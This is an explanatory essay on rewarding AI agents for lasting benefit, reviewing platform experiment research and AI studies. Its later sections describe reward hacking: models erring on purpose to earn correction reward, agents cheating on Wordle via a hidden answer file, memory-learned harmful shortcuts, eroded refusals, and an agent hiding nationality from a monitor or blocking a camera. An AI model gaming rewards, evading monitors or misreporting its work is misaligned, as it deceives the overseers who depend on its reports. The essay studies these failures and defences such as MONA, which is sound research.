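Online platforms have a lot of experience with this problem. The largest run tens of thousands of experiments a year. Most of these last no more than a few weeks, but the platforms care about results over quarters or years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, August 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop.

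The experts said that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign. Researchers at Microsoft, for instance, could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. The size of an effect changes more often. When Pinterest tested notification badges, the increase in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%.

The experts also found it hard to beat an *autosurrogate*, which is the target metric measured early. A platform that cares about viewing over six months would use viewing in the first week. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be the time saved on the first few subsequent tasks, rather than a score for tidy code, which predicted later success poorly in the studies above.

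The most detailed evidence comes from Netflix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, looked at 1,098 variants of the company's personalisation algorithms. They used 14 days of a metric to forecast its average over 63 days, and then compared the forecast with the actual result:

- The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.
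- Of the variants that the forecast would have launched, 79% also had a significant benefit after 63 days.
- The forecast identified 65% of the variants that had a significant benefit after 63 days.
- It would not have launched any variant that turned out to be significantly harmful.

The 95% agreement is less impressive than it looks. About 79% of variants had no significant effect after 63 days, so always predicting "no clear effect" would have been right that often. The reported figures are also slightly inconsistent. If 21% of the 63-day results were significant but only 13.5% of the forecasts were, agreement can't have exceeded 92.5%. And the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so the forecast is partly tested against the same data used to make it.

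Even so, the forecast is useful for choosing what to launch. At 65%, Netflix would need about 53% more tests to find the same number of improvements, but two-week tests could let it run up to four times as many. Training is more demanding, because a reward has to rank several attempts that may all be improvements. The workshop's experts mostly judged forecasts by whether they led to the same decision, which is easier than accurately predicting the size of an effect.

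### The exceptions resemble patches and repairs

Sigerson and colleagues list content quality among a few kinds of change for which reversals are more common. Facebook once ranked posts for a random group of users with fewer of its usual quality checks, including those against clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users.

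YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it had recovered by three months and later exceeded the comparison group's. The BP refinery's maintenance programme had a similar dip before its gains.

Lasting improvements often have downsides at first and benefits later, so the general finding that an effect's sign rarely reverses is least reassuring for them. If the early measurement includes the downsides of a repair but little of its benefit, even an autosurrogate will rank the patch above the repair. Sigerson and colleagues also point out that a permanent change breaks the surrogacy assumption because it keeps affecting users after the experiment ends, as a repair to shared code does.

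Short tests can miss much of a change's lasting effect. In an experiment on the music service Pandora, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*) gave nearly 35 million listeners different numbers of adverts for 21 months. In the first month, 1% more advertising reduced listening by about 0.02%. By the end, the reduction was about 0.07%. Most of the loss came from people listening on fewer days or leaving Pandora, rather than from shorter sessions.

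Goli and colleagues then tried to estimate the effect from records of 18 million listeners whose advertising had not been experimentally varied. In the experiment, one extra advert per hour reduced listening by 2.1%. A simple comparison of the records gave 3.5%. Adjusting for age, location and past listening made the estimate worse, at 6.3%, and a more elaborate method gave 11.5%. Estimates from the records also suggested that more advertising would reduce paid subscriptions, but it increased them.

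One reason is that advertisers limit how often the same person hears an advert. Heavy listeners run out of adverts, so heavy listening is correlated with fewer adverts in the records even if the adverts have no effect. The estimates here were for advertising effects, but a surrogate index learned from records can go wrong in the same way, by treating a correlation between early and later behaviour as causal.

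The workshop's experts therefore preferred to learn forecasts from experiments, though few platforms have run enough long experiments to do so. Even a few long experiments can show whether a forecast works, and Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing substitutes for a well-run one. They also acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time. Companies tend to stop experiments with very large effects early, so the ones that run long are not a representative sample.

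### Good marks now, worse marks later

Human teaching is an especially clear example of early and later results diverging. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010), Carrell and West studied more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy. The academy randomly assigns students to professors in required introductory courses, gives everyone in a course the same exams, and requires more advanced courses later. Carrell and West could therefore compare professors by how their students did in the introductory course and in later ones.

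Introductory calculus professors who raised their students' marks most in that course tended to lower their marks in later related courses. Students gave these professors higher ratings. Less experienced professors without doctorates got better results in the introductory course, while those with more experience and higher qualifications did more for later performance.

An autosurrogate would fail here, even though the early and later outcomes are both exam marks. Students who do well in introductory calculus generally do well later, so an index based on individual students would reward a professor for raising introductory marks. But a professor can raise those marks by drilling students for the exam, which may leave them less prepared for the next course. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because Carrell and West couldn't observe exactly what each professor did differently. The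 study does show that pay based on exam results or student ratings could favour the wrong professors.

### Showing the evaluator what happened next

Developers often train chat models on people's ratings of their answers. When an answer is advice, people who rate it immediately are partly guessing how it will turn out, and the model can influence that guess by making the advice sound better than it is. In January 2025, Liang, Hu and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*), in which evaluators see a simulation of the advice's consequences before they rate it.

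Their main experiment concerned a shopping assistant. The assistant could see the price and features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. Training worked as follows:

1. A simulated customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, talks to the assistant and decides whether to buy.
2. A language model acting as a simulator works out the consequence, such as whether the television meets the requirement.
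3. The evaluator sees the conversation and the consequence, and chooses the better of two such interactions.
4. The trainer uses these choices to train the assistant.

The comparison method used immediate ratings, without the simulated consequence. Liang and colleagues set *true utility* at 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product did not meet the requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. When they trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but true utility fell below zero. The assistant learned to make false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution. When they trained on hindsight ratings, both satisfaction and true utility rose.

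They then tested the trained assistants with 200 people, half using each version. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
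| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants were equally popular at first, so immediate ratings alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer the more honest one. The benefit also extended beyond shopping. On one benchmark's tests for made-up information, average accuracy was 0.50 after hindsight training, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.44 for the original model.

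All the training feedback came from a language model acting as the evaluator. The participants in the human test followed assigned requirements rather than spending their own money on things they wanted. Each conversation also led to a single decision with one easily checked consequence. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events will need more adaptable simulations.

They argue that hindsight works even with an inaccurate simulator, provided the simulator isn't shown the conversation, because the assistant then can't improve the simulated outcome through what it says. This is only partly right, because the assistant still influences what the customer buys and could learn to recommend products that the simulator overrates. That risk is minor when the simulator only has to compare a product with a requirement.

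The risk is greater for an agent that writes software. A simulator that predicts how next month's tasks will go has to read the agent's code and notes, so the agent's output can directly influence the forecast. A comment confidently claiming that the date fault is gone might have the same effect as a false claim about a television. Developers can often avoid this by running a few later tasks instead of simulating them, but their resources limit how far ahead they can test.

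### When the forecast becomes the reward

In most of the studies above, researchers used a forecast to judge changes made for other reasons. But a reward based on the forecast affects which changes the agent makes.

Suppose that in a company's records, each additional percentage point of test coverage (the share of the code that tests run) is associated with 2 fewer incidents a year. The company uses this to forecast how many incidents its agent's work will prevent, and rewards the agent accordingly. The agent then raises coverage by 10 percentage points with tests that run the code but don't check its results. The forecast is 2 × 10 = 20 fewer incidents a year, but the new tests don't prevent any.

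The comparability assumption failed. In the old records, people had mostly written tests to find faults, so higher coverage meant that more of the code had been checked. This relation did not hold for the agent's tests. Surrogacy also failed, because at the same level of coverage, a program with the agent's tests has more incidents than one without them.

Random assignment wouldn't have corrected the forecast. If the company had let the agent work on a random half of its programs, it would have correctly found that the agent raises coverage by 10 points, and it would still have forecast 20 fewer incidents. The figure of 2 incidents per point may also have been too high from the start, since careful teams probably write more tests and also have fewer incidents for reasons other than their tests.

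Athey and colleagues describe a similar problem with advertising. If past adverts were informative, the people who clicked were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted sales. With clickbait, people click without being interested in the product. They suggest adding another early measurement, such as time spent on the website. The company could likewise introduce faults on purpose and count how many the new tests catch. Empty tests would then earn no reward, although the agent might still write tests that catch only the kinds of fault the company introduces.

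### Why the platform evidence doesn't carry over

An agent trained on the forecast tends to move the early measurements further than ordinary changes do, and this makes errors larger. In the simple weighted version of the index, the error from a broken relation is

error = (old b − new b) × ΔS

For the empty tests, the old b is 2 and the new b is 0. An ordinary change that raised coverage by half a point with such tests would give an error of 1 incident. The agent raised coverage by 10 points, so the error is 20 incidents. In Athey and colleagues' more general formula, the error is also small when a change has little effect on the early measurements.

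Training also steers the agent toward the changes with the highest forecasts, which may be the ones the index gets most wrong. Suppose an agent could make any of 1,000 changes. For 990 of them, the index forecasts 0 to 5 fewer incidents and is exactly right. The other ten add empty tests, which the index forecasts will prevent 20 incidents each but which actually prevent none. The index is right about 99% of the changes, but an agent that picks the highest forecast will always choose empty tests.

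Netflix's 95% is an average of this kind. The company's engineers had designed the variants to improve recommendations, and the researchers applied the forecast afterwards. The result is therefore weak evidence about variants that an optimiser designs to score well on the forecast. Sigerson and colleagues warn that an index works well only for the kind of experiment it was learned from, and one of their experts described how a platform could break it. The platform notices that users who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, so it sends everyone a notification every 7 days. Activity on day 7 rises, but the users haven't formed the habit that made it a good predictor.

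Optimising a forecast can work when the choice of actions is limited. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) used six months of payments and reading to forecast long-term revenue from subscribers to *The Boston Globe*, then used the forecasts to decide who should get a discount. The resulting policy performed about as well as one based on actual long-term revenue, although Sigerson and colleagues note that the comparison had little statistical power. Yang and colleagues estimated that their approach would bring in $4–5 million more over three years.

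Their policy could only choose from a short list of offers, such as a gift card or a lower price for eight weeks, so it could not fake payments or reading. An agent with access to a code base can invent actions that nobody considered when collecting the historical data.

A company that uses a forecast as a reward can still check it against real outcomes for a random sample of programs. Suppose its programs average 40 incidents a year each, and incidents occur independently. After a year, the company compares four programs that have the agent's tests with four that don't. If the tests do nothing, the two averages will typically differ by about 4.5 incidents or less, so the company could tell that a forecast difference of 20 was wrong. Real programs vary more, so the company would need a larger sample.

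Smaller errors are much harder to catch. The company would need about 80 programs in each group to detect a forecast that is wrong by only 2 incidents. It would also have to repeat the check as training continues, because the agent may find ways to raise the forecast that weren't in the earlier sample.

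## How measures of lasting benefit get gamed

Results measured later are harder to fake than forecasts, but an agent can still influence them. It may affect what the developer compares them with, which tools later agents have to use, and when problems appear. An agent can learn any of these behaviors by trial and error, without planning them, because training reinforces whatever raised the score.

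| How an agent can earn the reward without the benefit | Measures it defeats | Evidence in AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering the starting point | Improvement over the agent's own earlier work | Observed within single answers, predicted across tasks |
| Making later work depend on its tools | Counts of use, tests that remove the tool | Predicted, though agents have made tool calls that served no purpose |
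| Storing answers or shortcuts that fit later tests | Success on later tasks | Observed |
| Neglecting work that nobody measures | Any measure that covers only part of the work | Observed |
| Pushing costs past the end of the measurement | Any measure with a known end date | Predicted |

### Lowering the starting point

Suppose 60% of later tasks on a program succeed, and the developer rewards any rise in this rate since the last measurement but doesn't penalize drops. An agent that raises the rate to 65% earns 5 points. An agent that first lets it fall to 50% and then raises it to 65% earns 15 points for the same final result. The rollback reward for skill edits would have this weakness if a trainer added it up over successive edits, because it doesn't penalize an edit that makes a skill worse, and the next edit can then earn more by repairing the damage.

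Language models have learned to make mistakes on purpose when rewarded for correcting them. Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, trained a model to answer a question about an image and then correct itself within the same response. They tried a reward of 1 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, 0.75 for two right answers, 0 for two wrong ones and −0.25 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. A model that knew the answer could therefore earn a third more by getting it wrong first and then correcting it. After about 200 training steps, the model was reasoning correctly, deliberately giving a wrong first answer and then making a trivial correction. Its overall reasoning eventually got worse.

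Ding and colleagues fixed this by leaving the first answer out of the training update and penalising the model for drifting from a reference model's first answers. This works much like a frozen baseline, but it doesn't always succeed. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports that an earlier method with a similar penalty on the first answer made the training of small models collapse.

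Another solution is to set the rewards so that a model can't score higher by failing first. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, trained a model to defend or revise its answers when challenged. A right first answer earns 1 point, and keeping it earns another. A wrong first answer followed by a right one also earns at most 2 points in total.

The problem is older than language models. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a bicycle-riding agent from 1998 that earned reward for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in small circles without ever reaching it. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) shows that with a bonus like this, total reward grows in proportion to the number of circles. Potential-based shaping prevents this by also subtracting reward when the agent loses progress. In the example above, the agent would lose 10 points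 for the slip and gain 15 for the recovery, which leaves the correct 5.

A *frozen baseline* gives the same answer. The developer keeps a copy of the program from before the agent started and compares all later versions with it, so the credit is 65 − 60 = 5. The developer needs to rerun the old copy on the new tasks, because its old score may come from easier ones. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* that an agent without memory succeeded on about 75% of the first tasks in WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, but on fewer than 40% after task 150. The later tasks are harder, so in reverse order the same agent would appear to improve greatly without learning anything. An agent that can choose the order of its work could create a low starting point by doing the hard tasks first, although nobody seems to have reported this.

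Scores also vary by chance. On 180 of the tasks, three identical runs without memory differed by up to 4.4 points, and three runs with ReasoningBank differed by up to 7.8. A single comparison could easily miss a real gain of 5 points or show one that doesn't exist.

### Making later work depend on the agent's tools

Suppose a program handles dates with a standard library. An agent writes its own date tool and changes 40 files to call it, but later tasks still succeed 60% of the time. Counting uses would make the tool look very valuable, and so would a bonus like SAGE's for calling stored skills.

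A removal test would be even more misleading. If the developer deletes the tool, the 40 files stop working and success falls to nearly zero, so the tool gets credit for almost 60 points. Its real effect is zero, because those files would otherwise have called the standard library. The developer needs to compare the program with a version in which the agent never introduced the tool, such as a frozen copy from before the change.

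There appears to be no published case of an agent doing this to earn a reward for lasting benefit. The closest evidence comes from *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which studied research agents trained to give correct answers and to call search tools in the right format. Some agents came to rely on a narrow set of tools. Some also called tools without using the results, so changing what a tool returned did not change the agent's reasoning or answer.

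Ma and colleagues added rewards for citing the evidence and for responding when the evidence changes. These rewards are a good test for decorative calls, but they measure whether a tool's output is used rather than whether the tool helps. The unnecessary date tool would pass easily, because changing its output would affect everything that calls it.

### Storing what fits the tests

If an agent can find the answers to later tests, it may collect them instead of improving its work. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes coding agents that passed tests by fetching a project's published fix rather than working it out from the bug report. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that 73.8% of optimisations on KernelBench, which involves speeding up GPU programs, improved the visible score without improving results on held-out tasks. On the ALE-Bench programming contests, the figure was 46.8%. In an experiment on a training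 method called MONA, an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote weak tests that its own later code could pass.

Those shortcuts each served a single task, but an agent with memory can reuse them, which makes them more valuable. In May 2026, Roth, Samanta and colleagues tested this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* with the word-guessing game Wordle. They hid a file containing the answer among other files that the models could explore, and had each model play ten games in a row with memory of the earlier ones. In 20 runs each, GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games before they first cheated, but after cheating once they almost always cheated again. Two other models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, never cheated in this setup.

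There are simpler explanations for the cheating that Roth and colleagues call "addictive". A model that has found the file no longer has to search for it. A run with one cheat is also more likely to come from a model prone to cheating. And the benchmark's standard Wordle prompt doesn't forbid reading other files, so some models may not have considered this cheating. In separate tests, Roth and colleagues explicitly forbade hacking, and models did it less often but didn't stop.

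The result is still a warning for anyone who rewards later success. Remembering where the file is really does raise the later scores, since erasing the memory would lower them. A reward that covers all ten games instead of one could therefore count the discovery up to ten times.

### Shortcuts learned from memory

An agent can also learn a shortcut from a record of what earned good ratings. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and their ratings. In more than 60% of cases, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that had scored well before but harmed the user or the company. They never chose such actions when the histories were removed. In one medical case, a model whose history showed good ratings for reassurance advised a person who had been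 shot to breathe deeply.

The researchers wrote these histories to point towards the shortcut, so the 60% shows how easily a misleading record can influence a model, not how often such records arise. A simulation of 100 rounds of customer service comes closer to showing how often they arise, because the agent, based on Qwen2.5-72B, collected its own experience. Shao and colleagues gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe, so a developer who stopped checking after round 50 would have missed the change. Shortly before the change, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

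*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) extended this test. Its appendix describes 41 cases, each with three successful memories, three failed ones and a new request. In the service cases, unconditional refunds have high ratings and following the policy has low ones. In the medical cases, risky reassurance has high ratings and cautious but unnecessary treatment has low ones. The worst medical outcomes are mostly missing because nobody gave feedback on them.

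Shi and colleagues used the test on models that had trained themselves on coding and reasoning problems they had created. In their ANCHOR system, a separate model reviews this training and adds its comments to the prompts for later steps. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model resisted the shortcut.

| Original model | Before self-training | After self-training | With a fixed safety prompt | With ANCHOR |
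|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 53.7 | 58.5 | 56.1 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.1 | 36.6 | 41.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 58.5 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 73.2 | 65.9 | 68.3 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.1 | 29.3 | 39.0 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0 | 34.1 | 43.9 | 73.2 |

Self-training lowered resistance in five of the six models, although the training had nothing to do with refunds or patients. Each case is worth 2.4 points, so the three Coder models changed by three cases or fewer, while the other three models each lost 8 to 11. ANCHOR recovered about half of the loss for Qwen2.5-7B and nearly all of it for Qwen3-4B, and it raised Qwen3-8B above its level before self-training.

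Telling agents to treat memories as references rather than rules also helps a little. When Shao and colleagues did this, the average rate of harmful choices in their cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

Agents that grade their own memories have a related problem. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini et al., 2026) found that these agents gave inflated scores to wrong answers, then relied on those answers in later tasks. Self-graded memory was still slightly better than no memory, with accuracy of 54.0% versus 52.4% on a benchmark of database queries. Correcting the inflated scores raised accuracy to 56.9%. Using a stronger model as the judge didn't solve the problem, because its mistakes tended to coincide with the agent's. Evidence from a different source, such as running the code, can be more useful than a stronger judge.

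Shared memory can also spread a shortcut from one agent to others. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that agents picked up cheating strategies from code and memories left by other agents. On hard tasks, the cheating sometimes continued after the original agent had gone. A measure of lasting benefit that relies on test results could reward the first agent each time a later agent passes by cheating.

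### Neglecting what nobody measures

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991 for employees who divide their time between several tasks. If an employer can measure only some of the tasks, a large bonus for those draws effort away from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

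In a simple version of the argument, an agent receives a reward of α₁ for each minute of measured work and α₂ for each minute of unmeasured work. It has a reason to do both only if α₁ = α₂. But the developer can't reward work that nobody measures, so α₂ is zero, and any positive α₁ leads the agent to spend all its time on measured work.

Suppose an agent has 50 minutes to divide between code that helps later tasks pass their tests (m minutes) and documentation for human maintainers (u minutes). Both have diminishing returns, and the total value is √m + √u. Spending 25 minutes on each gives a total of 5 + 5 = 10. If the agent is rewarded only for test results, it spends all 50 minutes on the code, for a total of 7.1. The developer sees the measured part rise by 41%, from 5 to 7.1, while the total value falls by 29%.

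Holmström and Milgrom conclude that the best bonus for measured work may be small or zero. This assumes employees will do some of each task for a fixed wage. A trainer using GRPO can't weaken the incentive just by shrinking the reward, because GRPO ignores the scale of rewards, but could do so with a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model or a shorter training run. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. Similarly, a developer could have one agent write the code and another, not trained on test results, write the documentation.

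Adding more measures doesn't necessarily help. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that earned separate rewards for several desirable behaviours and for a correct answer. Late in training, its total reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The suggested fix is to reward the behaviours only when the answer is correct. For lasting improvements, that would mean rewarding new tests or documentation only if later tasks go well. The agent could then no longer earn reward from empty tests that raise coverage. It would still have no reason to do useful work that the reward doesn't measure.

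Qualities that nobody measures can also deteriorate even when an agent doesn't shift effort away from them. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent collect strategies over three rounds of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In another test, they let a system improve its own workflow for writing code, and its refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. A score for coding alone would not have shown these changes. The second system's new workflow looked harmless. It wrote three solutions and combined them, but it tended to choose the most detailed one, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous.

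### Leaving the costs for later

Suppose an agent can freeze a library at its current version instead of updating it. This saves 2 minutes per task until the fifteenth, when the old version stops working and the upgrade takes 90 minutes. If the developer measures only the first ten tasks, freezing the library appears to save 20 minutes, but over all 15 it adds a net 62 minutes.

Managers in Repenning and Sterman's study did much the same when they skipped maintenance to meet a target. There seems to be no published experiment in which an AI agent learned to delay problems until after a measurement ends, so this remains a prediction for AI systems. The prediction is fairly safe because the agent doesn't need to know when the measurement ends. If every training chain has ten tasks, attempts that freeze the library will score higher and training will reinforce them.

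Ending the chain at random helps. Suppose each task has a 90% chance of being followed by another, so that chains still average ten tasks. The chance of reaching the fifteenth is 23%, so the expected time lost to the upgrade is 20.6 minutes. Freezing the library saves an expected 15.4 minutes before that point, so it now loses about 5 minutes on average. But a random ending has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9. If the upgrade came at the fiftieth task, its 90 minutes would add only about half a minute to the expected loss, and freezing the library would again save time on average.

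### What each defence costs

| Defence | Main cost | What it catches best | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random withholding | Some tasks go without a useful tool | Tools and notes that agents use without benefit | Changes that other work already depends on |
| Frozen baseline | A second run of each later task | Lowered starting points and unnecessary dependence | Shortcuts that also fool the later tests |
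| Held-out later tasks | A steady supply of new tasks | Stored answers | Unmeasured work and later costs |
| Unannounced audits | Reviewers' time | Neglected work and foreseeable costs | Problems that reviewers can't recognise |
| Holding back part of the reward | Delay | Costs that appear before the final payment | Costs that appear after it |

Random withholding usually takes the least compute for notes and skills, because it needs no extra runs. If a skill raises success by 10 points, withholding it half the time lowers average success by 5 points, and withholding it a tenth of the time lowers it by 1. By TrackRL's weighting formula, 1,000 runs with the skill withheld from a tenth of them provide 36% as much information as an even split, with a fifth of the loss in success. But a developer can't withhold the date tool once 40 files call it.

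A frozen baseline requires no extra runs during training if every chain in a GRPO group starts from the same copy of the program and the trainer rewards the final success rate rather than the increase in it. After deployment, the developer has to run each later task twice, once with the current program and once with the frozen copy. The frozen copy will also stop working at some point, for example when an outside service changes. Comparing the current program with a broken copy can be fair if keeping up with such changes was the agent's job, but it is a poor comparison if any agent would have made the necessary fix.

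Held-out tasks take more work because someone has to keep writing them, and each reuse gives the agent or the selection process another chance to fit them. They can be effective. Srikanth and colleagues saw reward hacking fall as they used a hidden grade to select their research agents. The environment also has to be free of leaks. *MiMo-V2.6* used a separate agent to search its coding environments for exploits, fixed the ones it found, and repeated this until the agent found no more, though a more capable agent may still find some.

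Auditors can check things no test covers, such as the documentation, but each audit takes skilled time. Auditing a small random sample takes less time, but the agent must not be able to tell which work is in the sample. Suppose lowering the starting point gains 10 undeserved points and the developer audits 5% of the work. Even if every audit catches the cheating, the penalty has to exceed 10 / 0.05 = 200 points for cheating to lose points on average. If audits catch only half the cases, it has to exceed 400. Large, rare penalties are also noisy and slow to learn from, just like late rewards.

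There is encouraging but indirect evidence that reviewers don't need to check everything. Shi and colleagues found that reviewing a random 30–40% of the material gave nearly as much improvement as reviewing all of it, but their supervisor was giving advice, not trying to catch an agent that was hiding something. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, code review reduced cheating but sometimes rejected honest solutions.

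Holding back part of the reward takes little computation, but the part held back has to be large to remove the gain from gaming. In the example of the lowered starting point, the agent claims 15 points when it deserves 5. If the developer holds back 30% and cancels it after discovering the truth, the agent loses 4.5 points and keeps 10.5, more than twice what honest work would have earned. The developer would have to hold back at least two thirds of the reward to remove the gain.

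The delay is a bigger problem for AI agents than for employees. An employee who expects a bonus next year can take it into account today, but a model learns from a reward only when training applies it, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. The final reward can still help train its successor, but the old model may already have spent months freezing libraries.

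## Real long-run outcomes or a judge's forecast as the reward

A developer who wants to reward the date repair needs to measure or estimate its later benefit. They can wait until agents have done later tasks and measure the results, or they can ask a judge, either a person or a model, to estimate the benefit as soon as the repair is finished. Researchers disagree about which is safer. Real outcomes are harder to fake, but training on them reinforces anything that raises later scores, including weakening tests, misleading reviewers and leaving hints that steer later agents. Developers can penalise only the tricks they notice, so training keeps rewarding the rest.

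### Optimising one step at a time

The main proposal for using a judge came from Google DeepMind in January 2025. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, aims to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, where a hack needs at least two steps, such as writing weak tests and then bad code that passes them.

In state sᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action aᵢ with the highest value of

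r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

where E is the average over what might follow. MONA drops everything after the current step and favours the action with the highest value of

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the *approval*, the judge's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The judge can spend as long as it likes on the estimate, but it must not use what actually happened after the action.

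If each step is a whole task, ordinary training already does much of what MONA requires, because it stops counting rewards when the task ends. The developer would only have to add the judge's approval. For the date fault, a well-informed judge would give the patch −60, because it is expected to lead to 60 minutes of further patching over the next 20 tasks, and would give the repair 0. Subtracting the minutes spent now, 10 for the patch and 40 for the repair, gives totals of −70 and −40. Measuring the 20 tasks would give the same totals on average. But the judge's totals are available immediately, and they would not change if the agent found a way to make those 20 tasks look faster than they were.

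Farquhar and colleagues explain the difference using *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could get more reward by setting that thing directly. They prove that an agent trained in the ordinary way has control incentives over all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has them only over its current state, its immediate reward and the judge's approval. A MONA agent therefore gains nothing by preparing a hack that would only increase later rewards, even if it knows how, but it can still gain by misleading the judge now.

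The theorem covers only what training rewards, so it can't rule out a multi-step hack that the model learned elsewhere. The protection also depends on step size. If each step is a whole task, MONA removes the incentive for hacks that span several tasks but not for hacks within a single task. Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step no larger than the judge can evaluate accurately.

### Three tests with a hack available

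Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments that each contained a hack that increased reward. In each, both methods used the same rewards for individual steps, but only ordinary training passed later rewards back to earlier steps. The first two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps per episode.

**Writing tests and code.** The agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a solution. A language model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The solution's score depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned more reward than the agent trained with MONA, but its code did worse on held-out tests. Neither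 method rewarded coverage, but ordinary training discouraged thorough tests because they lowered the agent's score in the second step.

**Loan applications.** The agent rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, the right answer matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality 100% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and both agents learned to avoid nearly all penalties. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality. The other agent scored higher by learning to hide the nationality in its wording. Given two otherwise identical applications, it described the finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply, while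 the MONA agent's did not.

In a simple grid world, the agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode after the first box, unless the agent had blocked its view with the other box, which let the agent score twice. With a horizon of one step and approval based on a well-behaved policy, the agent pushed in one box as intended, but with a long horizon it blocked the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task, but at some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

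The experiments are good evidence that MONA removes an incentive that ordinary training creates. But the researchers built the hacks in, so the results don't show how often such incentives arise in practice. All three environments are also far simpler than maintaining a program for months. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the grid-world result and began to test judges that learn their approval from data. There appears to be no published test of MONA on coding agents doing long sequences of tasks.

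### When approval depends on results

In a further experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing the approval on a real result. The agent rewrote a loan application, a frozen model made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the rewriting. The agent could no longer coordinate its rewriting with later decisions of its own, because a separate model made the decisions and never changed. But the hack still returned, because the agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the tone influenced the frozen model's decisions.

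Rewarding proven lasting benefit works in the same way. For example, SkillOS rewards a curator for how well a frozen executor performs with the curator's skills, much as this experiment rewarded the summary for the frozen model's decision. A trainer does the same when rewarding a change to a program based on a later task run on top of it. These designs restore the incentive that MONA removes.

Rewarding long-run outcomes won't necessarily produce hacks. The loan reward was flawed from the start because it gave higher scores to decisions that followed nationality. If the results of later tasks measured exactly what the developer wanted, the agent could raise them only by doing useful work. The dispute is therefore mostly about how far developers can trust results that the agent had a chance to influence. They have more reason to trust hidden tests on a copy of the program that the agent can't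 reach than ratings from customers who have worked with the agent for months.

### Incentives that appear across episodes

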